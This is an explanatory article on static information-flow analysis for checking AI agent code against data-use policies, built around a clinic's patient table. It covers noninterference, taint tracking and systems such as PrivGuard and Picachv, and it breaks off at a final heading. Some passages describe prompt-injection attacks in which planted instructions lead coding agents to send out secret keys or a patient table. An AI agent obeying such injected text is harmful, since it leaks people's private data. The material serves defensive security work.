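# Static information-flow analysis for checking AI agent code against data-use policies

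## Labels, flows and noninterference

Information-flow control (IFC) is a branch of computer security that deals with where data goes after a program reads it. Its methods attach labels to data, follow the labels through a computation, and block any step that would carry the data somewhere a policy forbids. In static IFC, an analyser examines a program's code before it runs, and accepts the program only if it can prove that no run will break the policy. Researchers developed the core theory in the 1970s and early 1980s, often with military and government computers in mind, where the contents of a secret file must never end up in an unclassified one. The theory has a new use because AI agents now write and run code over other people's data, and the person who asked for the work may never read that code.

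A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program, the harness, lets it call tools. The model emits text in a fixed format that names an action, and the harness carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input for the next round. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) quotes a common short definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". One of the tools is often a code interpreter, so the action can be a whole program. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes such code as the medium in which agents reason and act, by creating it, executing it, observing what happens and revising it. For information-flow analysis, an agent is a program that calls a language model and runs code the model writes.

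Suppose a clinic keeps a table of its patients with four columns: name, age, region and diagnosis. The patients have attached a data-use policy to it, meaning a machine-readable statement of who may receive the data, in what form and for what purpose. Nobody may use the records of minors, and diagnoses may leave the clinic only as counts over groups of at least 20 people. A member of staff asks an agent to send a research partner the number of diabetes patients in each region. The agent writes this:

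```
rows   = read_table("patients")
cases  = [r for r in rows if r.age >= 18 and r.diagnosis == "diabetes"]
counts = count_by_region(cases)
report = {region: n for region, n in counts.items() if n >= 20}
send_email(partner, report)
```

The second line filters out minors and everyone without diabetes. The third groups the remaining patients by region and counts them, the fourth drops any region with fewer than 20 cases, and the last emails the result. A person reading these five lines can see that they do roughly what the patients asked for. It is harder to get a machine to verify this, both for this program and for any other the agent might have written.

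### Why permission to read is not enough

Access control, the usual set of rules about who may open what, does little to protect the table here. The clinic has to let the agent read the table so that it can count, and it has to let the agent send email. If the last line of the program were changed to `send_email(partner, rows)`, the program would email out every name and diagnosis using the same permissions as before.

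In *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, a survey of three decades of work, Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) note that access control restricts the release of information but not its propagation. Access control cannot solve this by granting read access only to programs that will not leak, because those are exactly the programs that obey an information-flow policy, and it cannot identify them.

Inspecting a program's output can't reliably show whether it leaks private data. Smith's *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis* gives the example of a tax-preparation program that must read its user's finances and send billing information back to the vendor. The user wants to know whether the billing message covertly includes the finances, but a program can easily disguise them.

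Attacks on real agents follow the same pattern. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) analyses eleven of them. In one, instructions hidden in a code file led Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to read secret keys from a settings file and then run `ping`, a small network utility, on an address that contained the keys. Looking up that address sent the keys to the attacker. Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but not for `ping`. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts the attack as both a failure of information flow and a breach of least privilege (the rule that a component gets only the permissions its task needs). A stricter list of commands would have stopped it, but the clinic cannot use that fix because its agent needs both the table and the email to do its job.

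### Labels, their ordering and the join

An information-flow analysis starts by marking a program's sources, where protected data enters, and its sinks, where data could do harm by leaving. In the clinic's program, `read_table` is a source and `send_email` is a sink. Each value from a source carries a label recording how secret the value is, and each sink has a label recording how secret a value it may receive.

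*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) gives the standard account of how labels behave. Its model has storage objects (files or program variables), processes that move information between them, a set of security classes, a relation that defines which class may flow into which, and an operator that gives the class of a result computed from several inputs. A system is secure if no sequence of operations can cause a flow that the relation forbids.

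A small version for the clinic needs only two properties, *identity* and *diagnosis*. A label is a set of these properties, so there are four labels: ∅, {identity}, {diagnosis} and {identity, diagnosis}. Data with label A may flow to a place with label B when A is a subset of B. When a program combines two values, the result's label is the join of their labels, which here is the union of the two sets. For simplicity, age and region count as public and have the label ∅.

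| Value | Label | To the research partner, ∅ | To the billing desk, {identity} | To the treating doctor, {identity, diagnosis} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region | ∅ | yes | yes | yes |
| Name | {identity} | no | yes | yes |
| Diagnosis | {diagnosis} | no | no | yes |
| Name with diagnosis | {identity, diagnosis} | no | no | yes |

Names and diagnoses are not comparable in this ordering, since neither may flow to a place meant only for the other. The levels from unclassified to top secret also form a lattice, but a simpler one in which any two levels can be compared. Denning used the same subset construction for a system holding medical, financial and criminal records.

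Denning argues that labels must form a lattice because any other arrangement would contradict itself. The flow relation has to be transitive. If *a* may flow to *b*, and *b* to *c*, a program can copy *a* to *c* in two steps, so banning the direct copy would achieve nothing. The join of two labels has to be at least as restrictive as each of them. If a policy allowed `c := a + b` but forbade `c := a`, a program could set *b* to zero and run the permitted line. The join also has to be the least restrictive such label, because if *a* and *b* may each flow to *c* separately, a program can copy them there one at a time and combine them. A lattice therefore cannot express a policy that lets a recipient have names or diagnoses but never both. With a lattice, any sequence of individually secure operations is also secure, so a checker can go through a program one line at a time.

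Checking the agent's program this way gives the value `counts` a label that includes *diagnosis*, because `counts` depends on which patients passed the test on diagnosis. The partner's mailbox has the label ∅, so the check refuses the email, although the patients would have been content with it. Unlike the bare lattice, the patients' policy contains a declassification, which is a deliberate, permitted release of information that the ordering alone would forbid.

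### Integrity and prompt injection

The labels so far measure confidentiality. Labels can also measure integrity, which is how far a value's origin deserves trust. Sabelfeld and Myers credit Biba with observing that the two are duals. Confidentiality keeps information from flowing to the wrong destinations, and integrity keeps it from flowing in from the wrong sources. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) phrases them as the questions "who may observe this data?" and "what sources influenced this data?"

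The same kind of lattice handles both confidentiality and integrity. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) sets out the two orderings most common in work on agents, public below secret and trusted below untrusted. Under the second ordering, trusted data may flow anywhere, but untrusted data, including any mixture of the two, may not flow into a place reserved for trusted data. Combining the orderings gives four labels. If a program joins a public, untrusted value from a web page with a secret, trusted value from the clinic's own table, the result is secret and untrusted, and must satisfy both sets of restrictions from then on.

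Sabelfeld and Myers point out that the duality has a limit, because a program can damage integrity simply by computing the wrong thing, without any contact with the outside world. If the agent's code miscounts asthma patients, the report is false even though no untrusted source has touched it, and flow labels will not catch the error.

The best-known attack on agents is prompt injection, which Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, describe as data that the agent meant only to read but obeys as an instruction. Suppose the diagnosis column allows free text, and someone has typed into one cell a request to send the whole table to an outside address. The agent reads a few rows to learn the format, so the cell enters the model's input, and the program the model writes ends with an extra line that emails the table to that address. This is an integrity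 failure, because a patient's record has influenced the choice of whom to email. *SPA* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents that keep information from one query to the next, states that low-integrity data should not influence actions that require higher-integrity inputs.

The loss of the table is a confidentiality failure that follows from the integrity failure, but either kind can happen alone. An injected instruction might make the agent send the partner false numbers without revealing any secret, and a model that nobody has attacked can still mail the wrong variable. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) makes the same distinction. Most of the system-level and model-level defences it reviews protect the integrity of what the agent executes, whereas privacy leakage is a question of confidentiality. Both matter to the clinic's patients. Their policy mentions only where their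 data may go, but checking only that would leave an attacker free to choose among all the destinations the policy allows.

### Explicit and implicit flows

Information can get from a source to a sink in two ways. An explicit flow copies a value, or computes with it. Here `p` is one patient's record:

```
msg = p.diagnosis
send_email(partner, msg)
```

The label on the diagnosis passes to `msg`, and the check at the sink finds it there. An implicit flow uses the route that execution takes through the program:

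```
if p.diagnosis == "diabetes":
    send_email(partner, "Good morning")
```

The text of this email is a constant, so its label is ∅. But a partner who has seen the program learns the diagnosis from the email's arrival. One email reveals one yes-or-no answer, and a loop over the table would give the partner a complete list of who has diabetes without putting a diagnosis in any message.

To catch flows of this kind, an analysis must track which conditions led execution to each line. Denning credits the idea to Fenton, who proposed attaching a label to the program counter, the part of a machine that tracks the current instruction. When execution enters a conditional, the program-counter label becomes the join of its old value and the condition's label, and it reverts when execution leaves. A write inside the conditional is allowed only if the join of the data's label and the program-counter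 label may flow to the destination. In the example, the data has the label ∅ and the condition has the label {diagnosis}. Their join may not flow to the partner, so the analysis rejects the email.

The partner also learns something when no email arrives. Denning noted that information flows whether or not the conditional statement executes, which is a particular problem for monitors that track only the branch a program takes.

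### What noninterference requires

Judging whether labels are tracked correctly requires a definition of a leak that does not mention the labels on intermediate values. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) provides one, called noninterference, for a machine that takes commands from users. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does with certain commands affects what the second group can see. The test is to delete the first group's commands from any sequence of commands and run the rest. The second group's view must be the same as it was with the full sequence.

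For a program that reads its inputs and finishes, the definition becomes a statement about two runs. Write *c* for the program, and μ and ν for two possible starting memories. Write μ ∼ ν when the two memories agree on all public data, though they may differ in what is secret. Write ⟨c, μ⟩ ⇓ μ′ when *c*, started in memory μ, runs to its end and leaves memory μ′. In a form close to the one that Chong, in *Language-Based Security*, gives in his lecture notes, *c* satisfies noninterference if, for all μ, ν, μ′ and ν′:

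μ ∼ ν  and  ⟨c, μ⟩ ⇓ μ′  and  ⟨c, ν⟩ ⇓ ν′   ⟹   μ′ ∼ ν′

If two runs of a program start with the same public data and both end, they produce the same public outputs, even if their secrets differ.

In the clinic example, the partner's mailbox is public memory, and each program runs on two versions of the table that are identical except for one adult's diagnosis. The explicit program fails because it sends a different email in each run. The implicit program also fails, because it leaves a greeting in the mailbox in only one of the runs. A program that counts adults per region without looking at diagnoses passes. The agent's own program fails because it reports 41 cases in the north in one run and 40 in the other. Noninterference makes no exception for small or harmless leaks, and any useful statistic about secret data violates it.

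For convenience, the definition applies only when both runs end, so it misses some leaks. A program that loops forever whenever the diagnosis is diabetes satisfies the definition, even though a partner who never receives any output can infer the diagnosis. The definition also assumes a deterministic program. The agent's five lines are deterministic, but a language model chooses its words at random, so a program that calls one needs a probabilistic version of noninterference.

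### Why no single run can show it

Many security rules, such as access control or "never write to the network after reading a file", can be checked for a single run using a complete log of that run. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) call these rules trace properties, where a trace is the record of one execution. They showed that noninterference is not a trace property, because whether one trace is acceptable depends on what other traces the system can produce.

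Suppose the clinic's log records that the agent sent the partner the line "North: 41". The program may have counted the patients, or it may have contained the number 41 as a constant copied from last year's published report, in which case the line revealed nothing about the table. The log is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires a second run on a table with different diagnoses.

Two runs are enough to prove that a program violates noninterference, but no small number of runs can prove that it complies. With 100 patients and a yes-or-no diagnosis, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible diagnosis columns, or about 10³⁰, and noninterference requires the same public output for all of them. Testing a thousand does not guarantee finding a leak that occurs only when one particular patient is ill. This matters for agents because the usual evidence for their good behaviour is a collection of transcripts,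 each of which records a single run.

Proof can establish the two-run property where testing cannot, and a technique called self-composition turns it into a one-run property that ordinary verification tools can handle. Barthe and colleagues developed the technique, which Clarkson and Schneider describe. It makes a copy of the program in which every variable has a new name, then puts the copy after the original, so that the combined program performs both runs in one. It is then enough to prove that if each public variable equals its renamed copy at the start, it still does at the end, whatever values the secret variables had. Clarkson and Schneider generalised the technique to any policy whose violations a fixed number of finite traces can expose.

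### Soundness, false alarms and taint tracking

An analysis is sound if it never accepts a program that violates the property. It may still reject safe programs, and every practical sound analysis does. For example, a program might branch on whether a patient has diabetes and store the word "done" in the same public variable in both branches. The outcome never varies, so the program satisfies noninterference, but a checker that forbids any write to a public variable under a secret condition will reject it. To accept such programs, the checker would have to determine that the two branches always have the same effect, and no algorithm can do that for all programs. Denning explicitly accepted this tradeoff and looked for restrictions under which the security of a system would be not only decidable but simple to decide.

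For the clinic, a false alarm holds up a legitimate report until somebody rewrites the program or overrules the checker, whereas a missed leak discloses a diagnosis irreversibly. That difference is the case for soundness, although people will eventually switch off a checker that raises too many alarms.

Taint tracking makes the opposite trade-off. It marks data at the sources and follows it to the sinks, usually through explicit flows only, so it would stop the first of the two-line programs above and pass the second. Garby and colleagues report that FIDES, one of the best-known information-flow systems for agents, deliberately does not track secrets through control flow that depends on data. How much this matters depends on the source of the risk. A model that makes a mistake will most likely email the wrong column, which is an explicit flow, and taint tracking is a reasonable defence against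 that. It is a weaker defence against code that an attacker has steered, because an attacker who knows that the tracker ignores conditionals can use one to leak the data.

Researchers disagree about when to check an agent's information flows. One approach is for the harness to analyse the agent's code first and run it only if it passes. This follows Denning and Denning's *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, in which a compiler proves, before a program runs, that its nonconfidential results cannot depend on confidential inputs. A related approach, represented by *Language-Based Agent Control*, is to make agents write in a typed language in which unsafe actions are hard or impossible to express. The third is to let the code run and carry the labels along with the data. FIDES keeps a confidentiality label and an integrity label for everything the planning model has read,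 and checks each tool call against them. CaMeL has a model write its plan as code and runs the plan in an interpreter that tracks flows. Garby and colleagues have built LLMbda, a small language in which every value carries a label and a machine-checked proof guarantees a form of noninterference. All of these approaches compete with what *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the dominant viewpoint, that developers should make the model itself robust against manipulation. They also share a difficulty that Denning and Denning's programs did not pose. When a program passes data to a language model, nobody can yet tell which parts of the input shaped the output, so the only safe label for the output is the join of the labels on everything the model read.

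## What data-use policies ask for, and how much of it is an information-flow property

Noninterference would stop the clinic's agent from doing its job, since it forbids even the regional counts that the patients have agreed to release. A usable policy therefore has to include a declassification that specifies whose records the program may use, what it may do to them and who may receive the result. A rule such as "Diagnoses may go to the research partner" is broader than the patients intended, because it would permit an email of the whole diagnosis column.

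A small change to the two-run definition captures most of this. The two patient tables must agree on all public data and also yield the same permitted report, meaning the same adult diabetes counts in every region with at least 20 cases. If the partner receives the same email in both runs, the email has revealed nothing beyond the permitted report. The agent's five-line program passes this test. A program that also emailed a count of 12 for a small region would fail, because another table could have 11 cases there and the same permitted report. A program that counted minors would also fail. A limit on what a program may release is therefore still an information-flow property, provided someone has defined the permitted release precisely.

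### Writing the policy in Legalease

Sen, Guha and colleagues (2014), in *Bootstrapping Privacy Compliance in Big Data Systems*, introduced a language for this called Legalease, and used it to check the code behind Microsoft's search engine, Bing. They meant it for company lawyers and for "privacy champions", the staff in product teams who review new features for privacy. A Legalease policy is a nest of ALLOW and DENY clauses in which each inner clause is an exception to the one around it. The clinic's rule on diagnoses might read:

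```
DENY DataType Diagnosis
     UseForPurpose Sharing
EXCEPT
  ALLOW DataType Diagnosis:Counted
```

The word after the colon is a typestate, a short record of what earlier programs have done to the data. The language uses typestates to express declassification. In the Bing policy, a truncated IP address is below a full one in the lattice of data types, so a clause can forbid using the full address in advertising but allow the truncated one.

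Legalease can also forbid using certain types of data together. The clause `DENY DataType Name, Diagnosis` blocks any program that uses both columns but doesn't block using either one alone. Denning's lattice cannot express this rule. The checker enforces it by examining the whole set of labels that reach a single program. It therefore doesn't stop two programs from each sending one column to the same recipient, who might be able to match them up.

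The rule about minors is harder to fit in. The Bing system attaches data types to columns, and a minor's diagnosis sits in the same column as an adult's. Wang, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *PRIVGUARD*, extended Legalease to cover rows as well, and added requirements for specific privacy techniques. PrivGuard, their system for checking data-analysis programs in Python, has six attributes:

| Attribute | What it restricts | How PrivGuard enforces it |
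|---|---|---|
| ROLE | Who may look at the result | Login, with a log for auditors |
| SCHEMA | Which columns the program may examine | Analysis of the program |
| FILTER | Which rows the program must exclude | Analysis of the program |
| REDACT | Which parts of a column the program must blank out | Analysis of the program |
| PRIVACY | Which protective technique the program must apply | Analysis of the program, which looks for calls to functions known to provide it |
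| PURPOSE | What the analysis is for | The analyst's own declaration, with a log for auditors |

The grammar is simpler than the original. A policy is one or more ALLOW clauses, each of which joins attributes with AND and OR, and there is no DENY. Each clause describes one sufficient way to comply. The clinic's policy needs two of them:

```
ALLOW ROLE ClinicStaff
  AND FILTER age >= 18

ALLOW ROLE ResearchPartner
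  AND SCHEMA age, region, diagnosis
  AND FILTER age >= 18
  AND PRIVACY Aggregation(20)
```

Staff may see anything about adults. The partner may see only results that a program has computed without names or minors and in groups of at least 20. The minimum of 20 is an addition to the published syntax. PrivGuard's list of PRIVACY techniques includes aggregation, but with no minimum group size. It also includes k-anonymity, under which every released record must match at least k−1 others in its identifying details, but the clinic releases no records. The language's designers did have minimum sizes in mind. *PrivFramework* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier system from some of the same researchers, gives the example of an owner who wants their data combined with that of 100 others before anyone processes it.

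A PrivGuard program returns its result to the analyst who submitted it, so the analyst's login is enough to establish the recipient's role. The agent's program instead specifies the recipient in its last line. A checker for agent code would have to match the address passed to `send_email` to a role in the policy, and reject the program if it could not.

### Base policy, owner's preference and guard policy

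Several people have a say over the same table, and PrivGuard gives each of them a separate policy. Data protection officers, lawyers and experts on the data write the base policy, which states the legal minimum. They start with a general encoding of the law and adapt it to the table. In an example based on HIPAA, the US health privacy law, they replace the general term for health information with the name of a cholesterol column and drop a rule about zip codes because the table has none.

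Each patient then sets a privacy preference by accepting the base policy or adding requirements to it. Finally, whoever submits a program attaches a guard policy, which states the requirements they commit to meeting. PrivGuard requires the guard policy to be at least as strict as the base policy, and it loads only the records of patients whose preferences are no stricter than the guard policy. It releases the result only once the program, alone or with later ones, satisfies the guard policy. Until then, the unmet requirements stay attached to the output as a residual policy.

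Suppose most of the clinic's patients accept the base policy, and some also want their region blurred to the nearest large city. If the agent submits its program with the base policy as its guard, PrivGuard leaves the second group out of the count. To include them, the agent has to adopt a stricter guard policy and blur the region for everybody. Stricter handling therefore gives the agent access to more data, which is a sensible incentive. However, a result such as "North: 41" counts only the patients whose terms the program met, and a research partner who does not know this will take it for a count of all adult patients.

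### Labels that operations lower

A Legalease clause lists conditions but not the order in which a program must meet them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PICACHV*, put the order into the labels themselves. Their system, Picachv, monitors database queries, and its labels form a single line:

L ⊑ N ⊑ A ⊑ T ⊑ H

Data labelled L is free to leave. N means that a program must add noise first, A that it must aggregate, and T that it must transform the data, for instance by redacting part of it. H is the most restrictive. Every cell in a table carries its own policy, which is either L or a chain:

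p ::= L | ℓ^O ⇝ p

Here ℓ is the cell's current label and O is the set of operations that can lower it to the next policy in the chain. *All of Us*, a US government health research programme, requires researchers to aggregate patients into groups of at least 20. Chen and colleagues write this rule as A^{sum, avg, max, min, …|20} ⇝ L.

Operations have labels too. Counting has the label A and redaction has the label T. When a query applies an operation to a cell, there are three possible outcomes:

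- If the operation is in O, the cell's policy steps down to the next one in the chain.
- If the operation is not in O but its label is at least as high as ℓ, the policy stays as it was.
- If the operation's label is lower than ℓ, the query stops with an error. This happens, for example, when a query tries to count values that it should have redacted first.

The clinic can give each adult's diagnosis the policy A^{count|20} ⇝ L. It can give every cell in a minor's row H^∅ ⇝ L, where the empty set means that no operation will ever lower the label. Suppose there are 41 adults with diabetes in the north and 12 on the coast, and a query counts the diagnosis cells in each region:

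North: 41 ≥ 20, so each of the 41 policies steps down to L, and the count has the policy L.

Coast: 12 < 20, so the 12 policies stay as they were, and the count has the policy A^{count|20} ⇝ L.

A final check, called the sink, releases only data labeled L. If the agent's program tried to send both counts, Picachv would block the result. The program's fourth line drops any region with fewer than 20 cases, so only the northern count reaches the sink, and it passes. If the agent had forgotten to filter out minors, the query would have failed earlier, because counting is labeled A and a minor's diagnosis is labeled H.

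When a query combines data from two owners, Picachv merges their chains. The merged chain contains every step that either owner demands, from the highest label to the lowest. Where both chains have a step with the same label, only the operations that both owners allow remain. Suppose a second clinic requires redaction and then counts or sums over at least 100 people:

(A^{count|20} ⇝ L) ⊎ (T^{redact} ⇝ A^{count, sum|100} ⇝ L) = T^{redact} ⇝ A^{count|100} ⇝ L

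A count that covers at least 100 people also covers at least 20, so the larger minimum applies to the joint data. If one clinic allowed only counts and the other only averages, the set of allowed operations would be empty and nobody could release the joint data. This is safe, but the owners may not have intended it.

Chen and colleagues wrote their policies and a formal model of database queries in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and proved a property they call relaxed noninterference. Under this property, a query either ends in an error or returns only L-labelled values that have gone through the operations their original policies required. Where a policy permits no release, they prove that the model enforces strict noninterference. The monitor is a separate Rust program that intercepts the query plan, the list of basic operations a database turns a query into, and updates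 a "shadow table" of policies as each operation runs. It therefore works for any programming language whose programs compile to such plans, but it relies on the planner to produce correct plans.

The theorem covers only the recorded history of each released value, so it guarantees less than the two-run definition requires. Under the published rules, the condition that selects rows does not affect the policies of the rows it keeps. A query could therefore select the patients with diabetes and return only their regions, which are public. The partner would receive "Coast" twelve times and, if it knew the query, would learn that twelve patients with diabetes live there. Sen and colleagues avoid this gap in the Bing system by treating every column in a filter condition as an input to the result.

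Picachv can also be slow. On a standard database benchmark, queries took 1.2 to 15 times as long with it as without it. In six analyses of health data, it correctly stopped two, one for exposing user identifiers and one for using groups that were too small. The checks took 3 to 59 times as long as the analyses, though each analysis ran in under a fifth of a second. Picachv does not cover free text such as clinical notes, which is a limitation for a clinic whose diagnosis column allows free text.

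### Purpose, deletion and legal judgement

So far the clinic's policy has concerned only what happens to the data. Real policies and privacy laws also restrict what the data is used for. The principle of purpose limitation forbids an organisation that collects data for one purpose from reusing it for an incompatible one. The patients might accept the use of regional counts for research but object to the use of the same counts to set insurance premiums. The agent's program and all its runs would be identical in both cases, so no property of the program's behaviour can distinguish them, whether it concerns single runs or pairs of runs.

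This is a serious objection to using information flow as the specification, and the builders of these systems largely concede it. Wang, Khan and colleagues call the PURPOSE attribute "inherently informal". PrivGuard accepts whatever purpose the analyst declares and logs it, so that auditors can later hold the analyst to it. Sen and colleagues infer a job's purpose from the team of the person who ran it, and mark the inference as low-confidence. Both substitutes are less reliable for agents. One agent may work for staff in every department, so its account is weak evidence of purpose. If the model writes the declaration itself, it's possible that no accountable person has read what is logged.

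Some legal grounds for using data require a judgement about the circumstances. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, allows an organisation to process personal data without consent if it has a "legitimate interest" that the person's own interests do not outweigh. In *Data Capsule*, Wang, Near and colleagues (2019) set out to encode what they call the formalisable subset of privacy law. They leave out legitimate interest, and say that public interest, legal obligation and contract are also almost impossible to formalise, so human auditors have to enforce them. Their encoding of the GDPR nevertheless includes clauses that allow health organisations to use personal information for public health. A checker can match those words against a declared purpose, but it cannot tell whether the declaration is true.

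A duty to delete data requires somebody to act by a certain date, but noninterference only forbids things, so a program that does nothing satisfies it. The Bing system handles this indirectly by estimating when each piece of data is due for deletion, marking it as expired two weeks earlier, and reporting any program that still uses it. *Data Capsule* proposes keeping a graph of everything derived from each person's data, and recomputing the derived results without that person's data when they ask for deletion. Neither method can recall a count that the agent has already emailed to the partner.

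Wang, Near and colleagues also give a rough estimate of how much of privacy law these methods can cover. They compared the GDPR, California's consumer privacy act, and the US laws on health and education records, and identified five common principles: transparency, consent, control over processing, the right to obtain one's data, and protection against re-identification. In their design, code analysis is used only for control over processing and protection against re-identification. The other three depend on keeping good records of what data exists, where it went and who agreed to what.

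A formal rule can also fail to give the protection people wanted, even if a sound checker enforces it perfectly. The *All of Us* rule, as Chen and colleagues encode it, allows a maximum over 20 people, even though a maximum is one person's value. Wang, Khan and colleagues encode HIPAA's list of details to remove, but note that recent research has shown that removing them does not really protect individuals.

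Hjerppe, Ruohonen and Leppänen (2020), in *Annotation-based Static Analysis for Personal Data Protection*, conclude that static analysis alone is not enough to achieve compliance with the GDPR. The regulation contains no exact technical requirements for a tool to check. It requires "appropriate" measures, which depend on the state of the art, cost, context and risk to people.

### Why enforce only part of a policy

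Hjerppe and colleagues still think static analysis is worth having, because the law asks for appropriate measures and a tool that catches common mistakes can be one of them. If a breach occurs, having invested in such a tool may also help an organisation show that it was not negligent. They borrow the standard of "good enough" coverage from software security, and their own Java tool is an example. Developers mark the classes that hold personal data and the code that may handle it, and the tool warns when such data turns up elsewhere. It does not warn if a program extracts a plain value, such as a name, from a marked object and writes it to a log.

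The amount of code is a stronger argument for partial enforcement. The Bing system processed about 1.1 million unique lines a day, and about a fifth of them changed from one day to the next. No team of reviewers could read that much, and agents that write a new program for every request pose the same problem for a clinic. Sen and colleagues could encode all of Bing's and Google's public promises about storing and using data on their servers, and checking the Bing policy against several weeks of activity took ten minutes. Their coverage was incomplete because many of the labels for column contents were guesses based on column names. After the researchers asked 12 development teams to confirm some of these guesses, 60% of the data-flow graph had reliable labels.

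The clinic's policy suggests dividing the work between a machine and a person. A machine can check whether each program the agent writes excludes minors, whether it counts in groups of at least 20, and which address it mails. A person can look into whether the partner is doing the research it promised, which the code doesn't show, when the collaboration begins and again when something changes. Wang, Khan and colleagues similarly say they aim to minimise human effort, not eliminate it. Partial enforcement becomes harmful if the clinic treats a passed check as proof of legal compliance and stops asking about purpose.

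### Who can write such a policy

A checker enforces the policy as written, including any mistakes in it. Wang, Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people through Twitter and WeChat to test whether ordinary people can read and write PrivGuard policies without training. Three questions tested whether participants understood a policy, and five required them to choose the correct encoding from four options.

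| Programming background | People | Errors in understanding | Errors in choosing an encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 8 of 21 (38%) | 11 of 35 (31%) |
| One language | 2 | 1 of 6 (17%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Two or more languages | 15 | 7 of 45 (16%) | 13 of 75 (17%) |
| Self-described experts | 6 | 2 of 18 (11%) | 4 of 30 (13%) |

The groups are small, and one has only two people, but participants who had never programmed made about twice as many errors as the rest. Every group struggled with the PRIVACY attribute because participants did not understand techniques such as differential privacy, which adds calibrated random noise so that a result reveals little about any one person. Wang, Khan and colleagues recommend that people without programming experience simply accept the base policy.

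Professionals did better with the original version of Legalease. Sen and colleagues gave 12 privacy champions at Microsoft a one-page explanation, which they read for 2.4 minutes on average, and asked them to write nine clauses. Their answers scored 4.65 out of 5 for correctness, although most had little programming experience. However, they read privacy policies for a living, and their version lacked the PRIVACY attribute that the untrained group failed to use correctly.

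For the clinic, this means staff should write the policy and patients should choose among a few clearly explained versions. PrivFramework already lets application developers offer such a menu. Owners can select a ready-made policy, fill in a number such as the minimum group size, or write their own. Patients choosing among the clinic's versions would have less control than the phrase "owner's policy" suggests, because someone else would have chosen the options.

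### Connecting code to legal terms

Even with a well-written policy, a checker needs to know that a column called `dx_code` holds diagnoses, and that diagnoses are health data in the legal sense. Recent work tries to standardise such classifications with the Data Privacy Vocabulary, a machine-readable list of types of personal data, purposes and legal grounds that a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) maintains. *Extending the W3C Data Privacy Vocabulary* (2026) adds terms for Germany's Health Data Use Act. It argues that health data needs both general concepts such as consent and specific medical purposes, and that the custom codes in existing health-record standards lack identifiers for these concepts that work across different laws. With shared identifiers, two clinics that merge their policies could at least be sure that they mean the same thing by "research".

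In *PrivDev*, Bernbeck, Ramalho and colleagues (2026) took the 122 types of personal data that a commercial scanner recognises in source code, and mapped each one to a term in the vocabulary and to GDPR provisions that might apply. Names matched exactly in 43 cases, and a language model proposed the other 79 mappings. Nine reviewers, a mix of software and legal people, judged those 79 and rated them correct in 558 of 706 clear verdicts. The reviewers agreed 72% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.25. Bernbeck and colleagues attribute the low alpha mainly to how often everyone answered "correct". Alpha was 0.06 for the ten mappings that involve the GDPR's specially protected categories, which include health data, and Bernbeck and colleagues accept that the reviewers really did disagree about those.

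Some of the trouble came from the names. The scanner's label "Emails" could mean the text of messages or a list of addresses, and the vocabulary has no term for a surname. The reviewers also noticed that browsing history is ordinary personal data, but stricter rules may apply once somebody uses it to infer political opinions. *PrivDev* also describes related work by Khedkar and colleagues (2026), who mapped pieces of Android code to the same vocabulary by hand to help privacy assessors, and interviewed 16 people about the results. Bernbeck and colleagues offer their links as prompts for human review, not findings of compliance. The links depend only on the type of data, so a diagnosis column would get the same links whether a program counted its entries for researchers or sold them to an insurer.

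## The case for analysing programs before they run

The clinic can look for leaks in its agent's program by reading the code or by watching it run. No single run can establish noninterference, but the code is the same for every patient table, so a proof about the code covers every table the clinic could hold.

An analyser can also examine both sides of every branch, which Wang and colleagues give as a main reason for making PrivGuard's checker static. The checker keeps the worse of the two outcomes, whereas a run-time monitor must either restrict the use of secrets in conditions or miss some implicit flows.

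Static analysis also has practical advantages. The analyser needs only the program and the policy, so checking a program cannot expose a patient's record. An approved program runs at full speed because it doesn't have to track labels on the data as it runs. The analyser also rejects a program before it has done anything, whereas a monitor may stop a program after it has sent the first of several emails.

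However, the analyser has to allow for combinations of events that never occur in practice, which leads to false alarms. Someone also has to label the data and describe the libraries that the program calls.

### Labels as types

Denning and Denning supported their compile-time checks with informal arguments. Later researchers tried to prove the checks correct by imagining a language whose values carry labels at run time and showing that the checks agree with those labels. Volpano, Smith and Irvine (1996), in *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis*, objected that this leaves open whether the run-time labels are correct. They rewrote the checks as a type system and proved noninterference from an ordinary definition of how programs run.

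A type system is a set of rules that a compiler applies to each part of a program, usually to catch mistakes such as adding a number to a piece of text. Here the types are security labels. Every variable has a fixed label. An expression's label is the join of the labels of the variables in it, and a constant has the lowest label, which is ∅ for the clinic. Write ⊑ for "may flow to", ⊔ for the join and pc for the program-counter label. The rules are then:

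- `x = e` passes if label(e) ⊔ pc ⊑ label(x).
- A conditional on `e` passes if both branches pass with pc raised to pc ⊔ label(e).
- A loop that repeats while `e` holds passes if its body passes with pc raised in the same way.
- A sequence of commands passes if each command passes.

The published rules impose the same restriction without a program-counter label. They give each command a type that sets a lower limit on the labels of the variables it writes to, and that limit must be at least as high as the label of every condition that encloses the command.

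Suppose `risk` has the label {diagnosis} and `greeting` has the label ∅. The first four lines below are secure, and the last two add a leak:

```
risk = 0
if p.diagnosis == "diabetes":
    risk = 1
greeting = "Dear colleague"
if risk == 1:
    greeting = "Dear doctor"
```

| Assignment | pc | Label of the value | Label of the variable | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `risk = 0` | ∅ | ∅ | {diagnosis} | passes |
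| `risk = 1` | {diagnosis} | ∅ | {diagnosis} | passes |
| `greeting = "Dear colleague"` | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ | passes |
| `greeting = "Dear doctor"` | {diagnosis} | ∅ | ∅ | fails |

The diagnosis would reach `greeting` via `risk`, through two conditionals, even though the program stores only constants. The checker finds the leak from one line and the conditions around it, without having to trace that route.

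### Why well-typed programs do not leak

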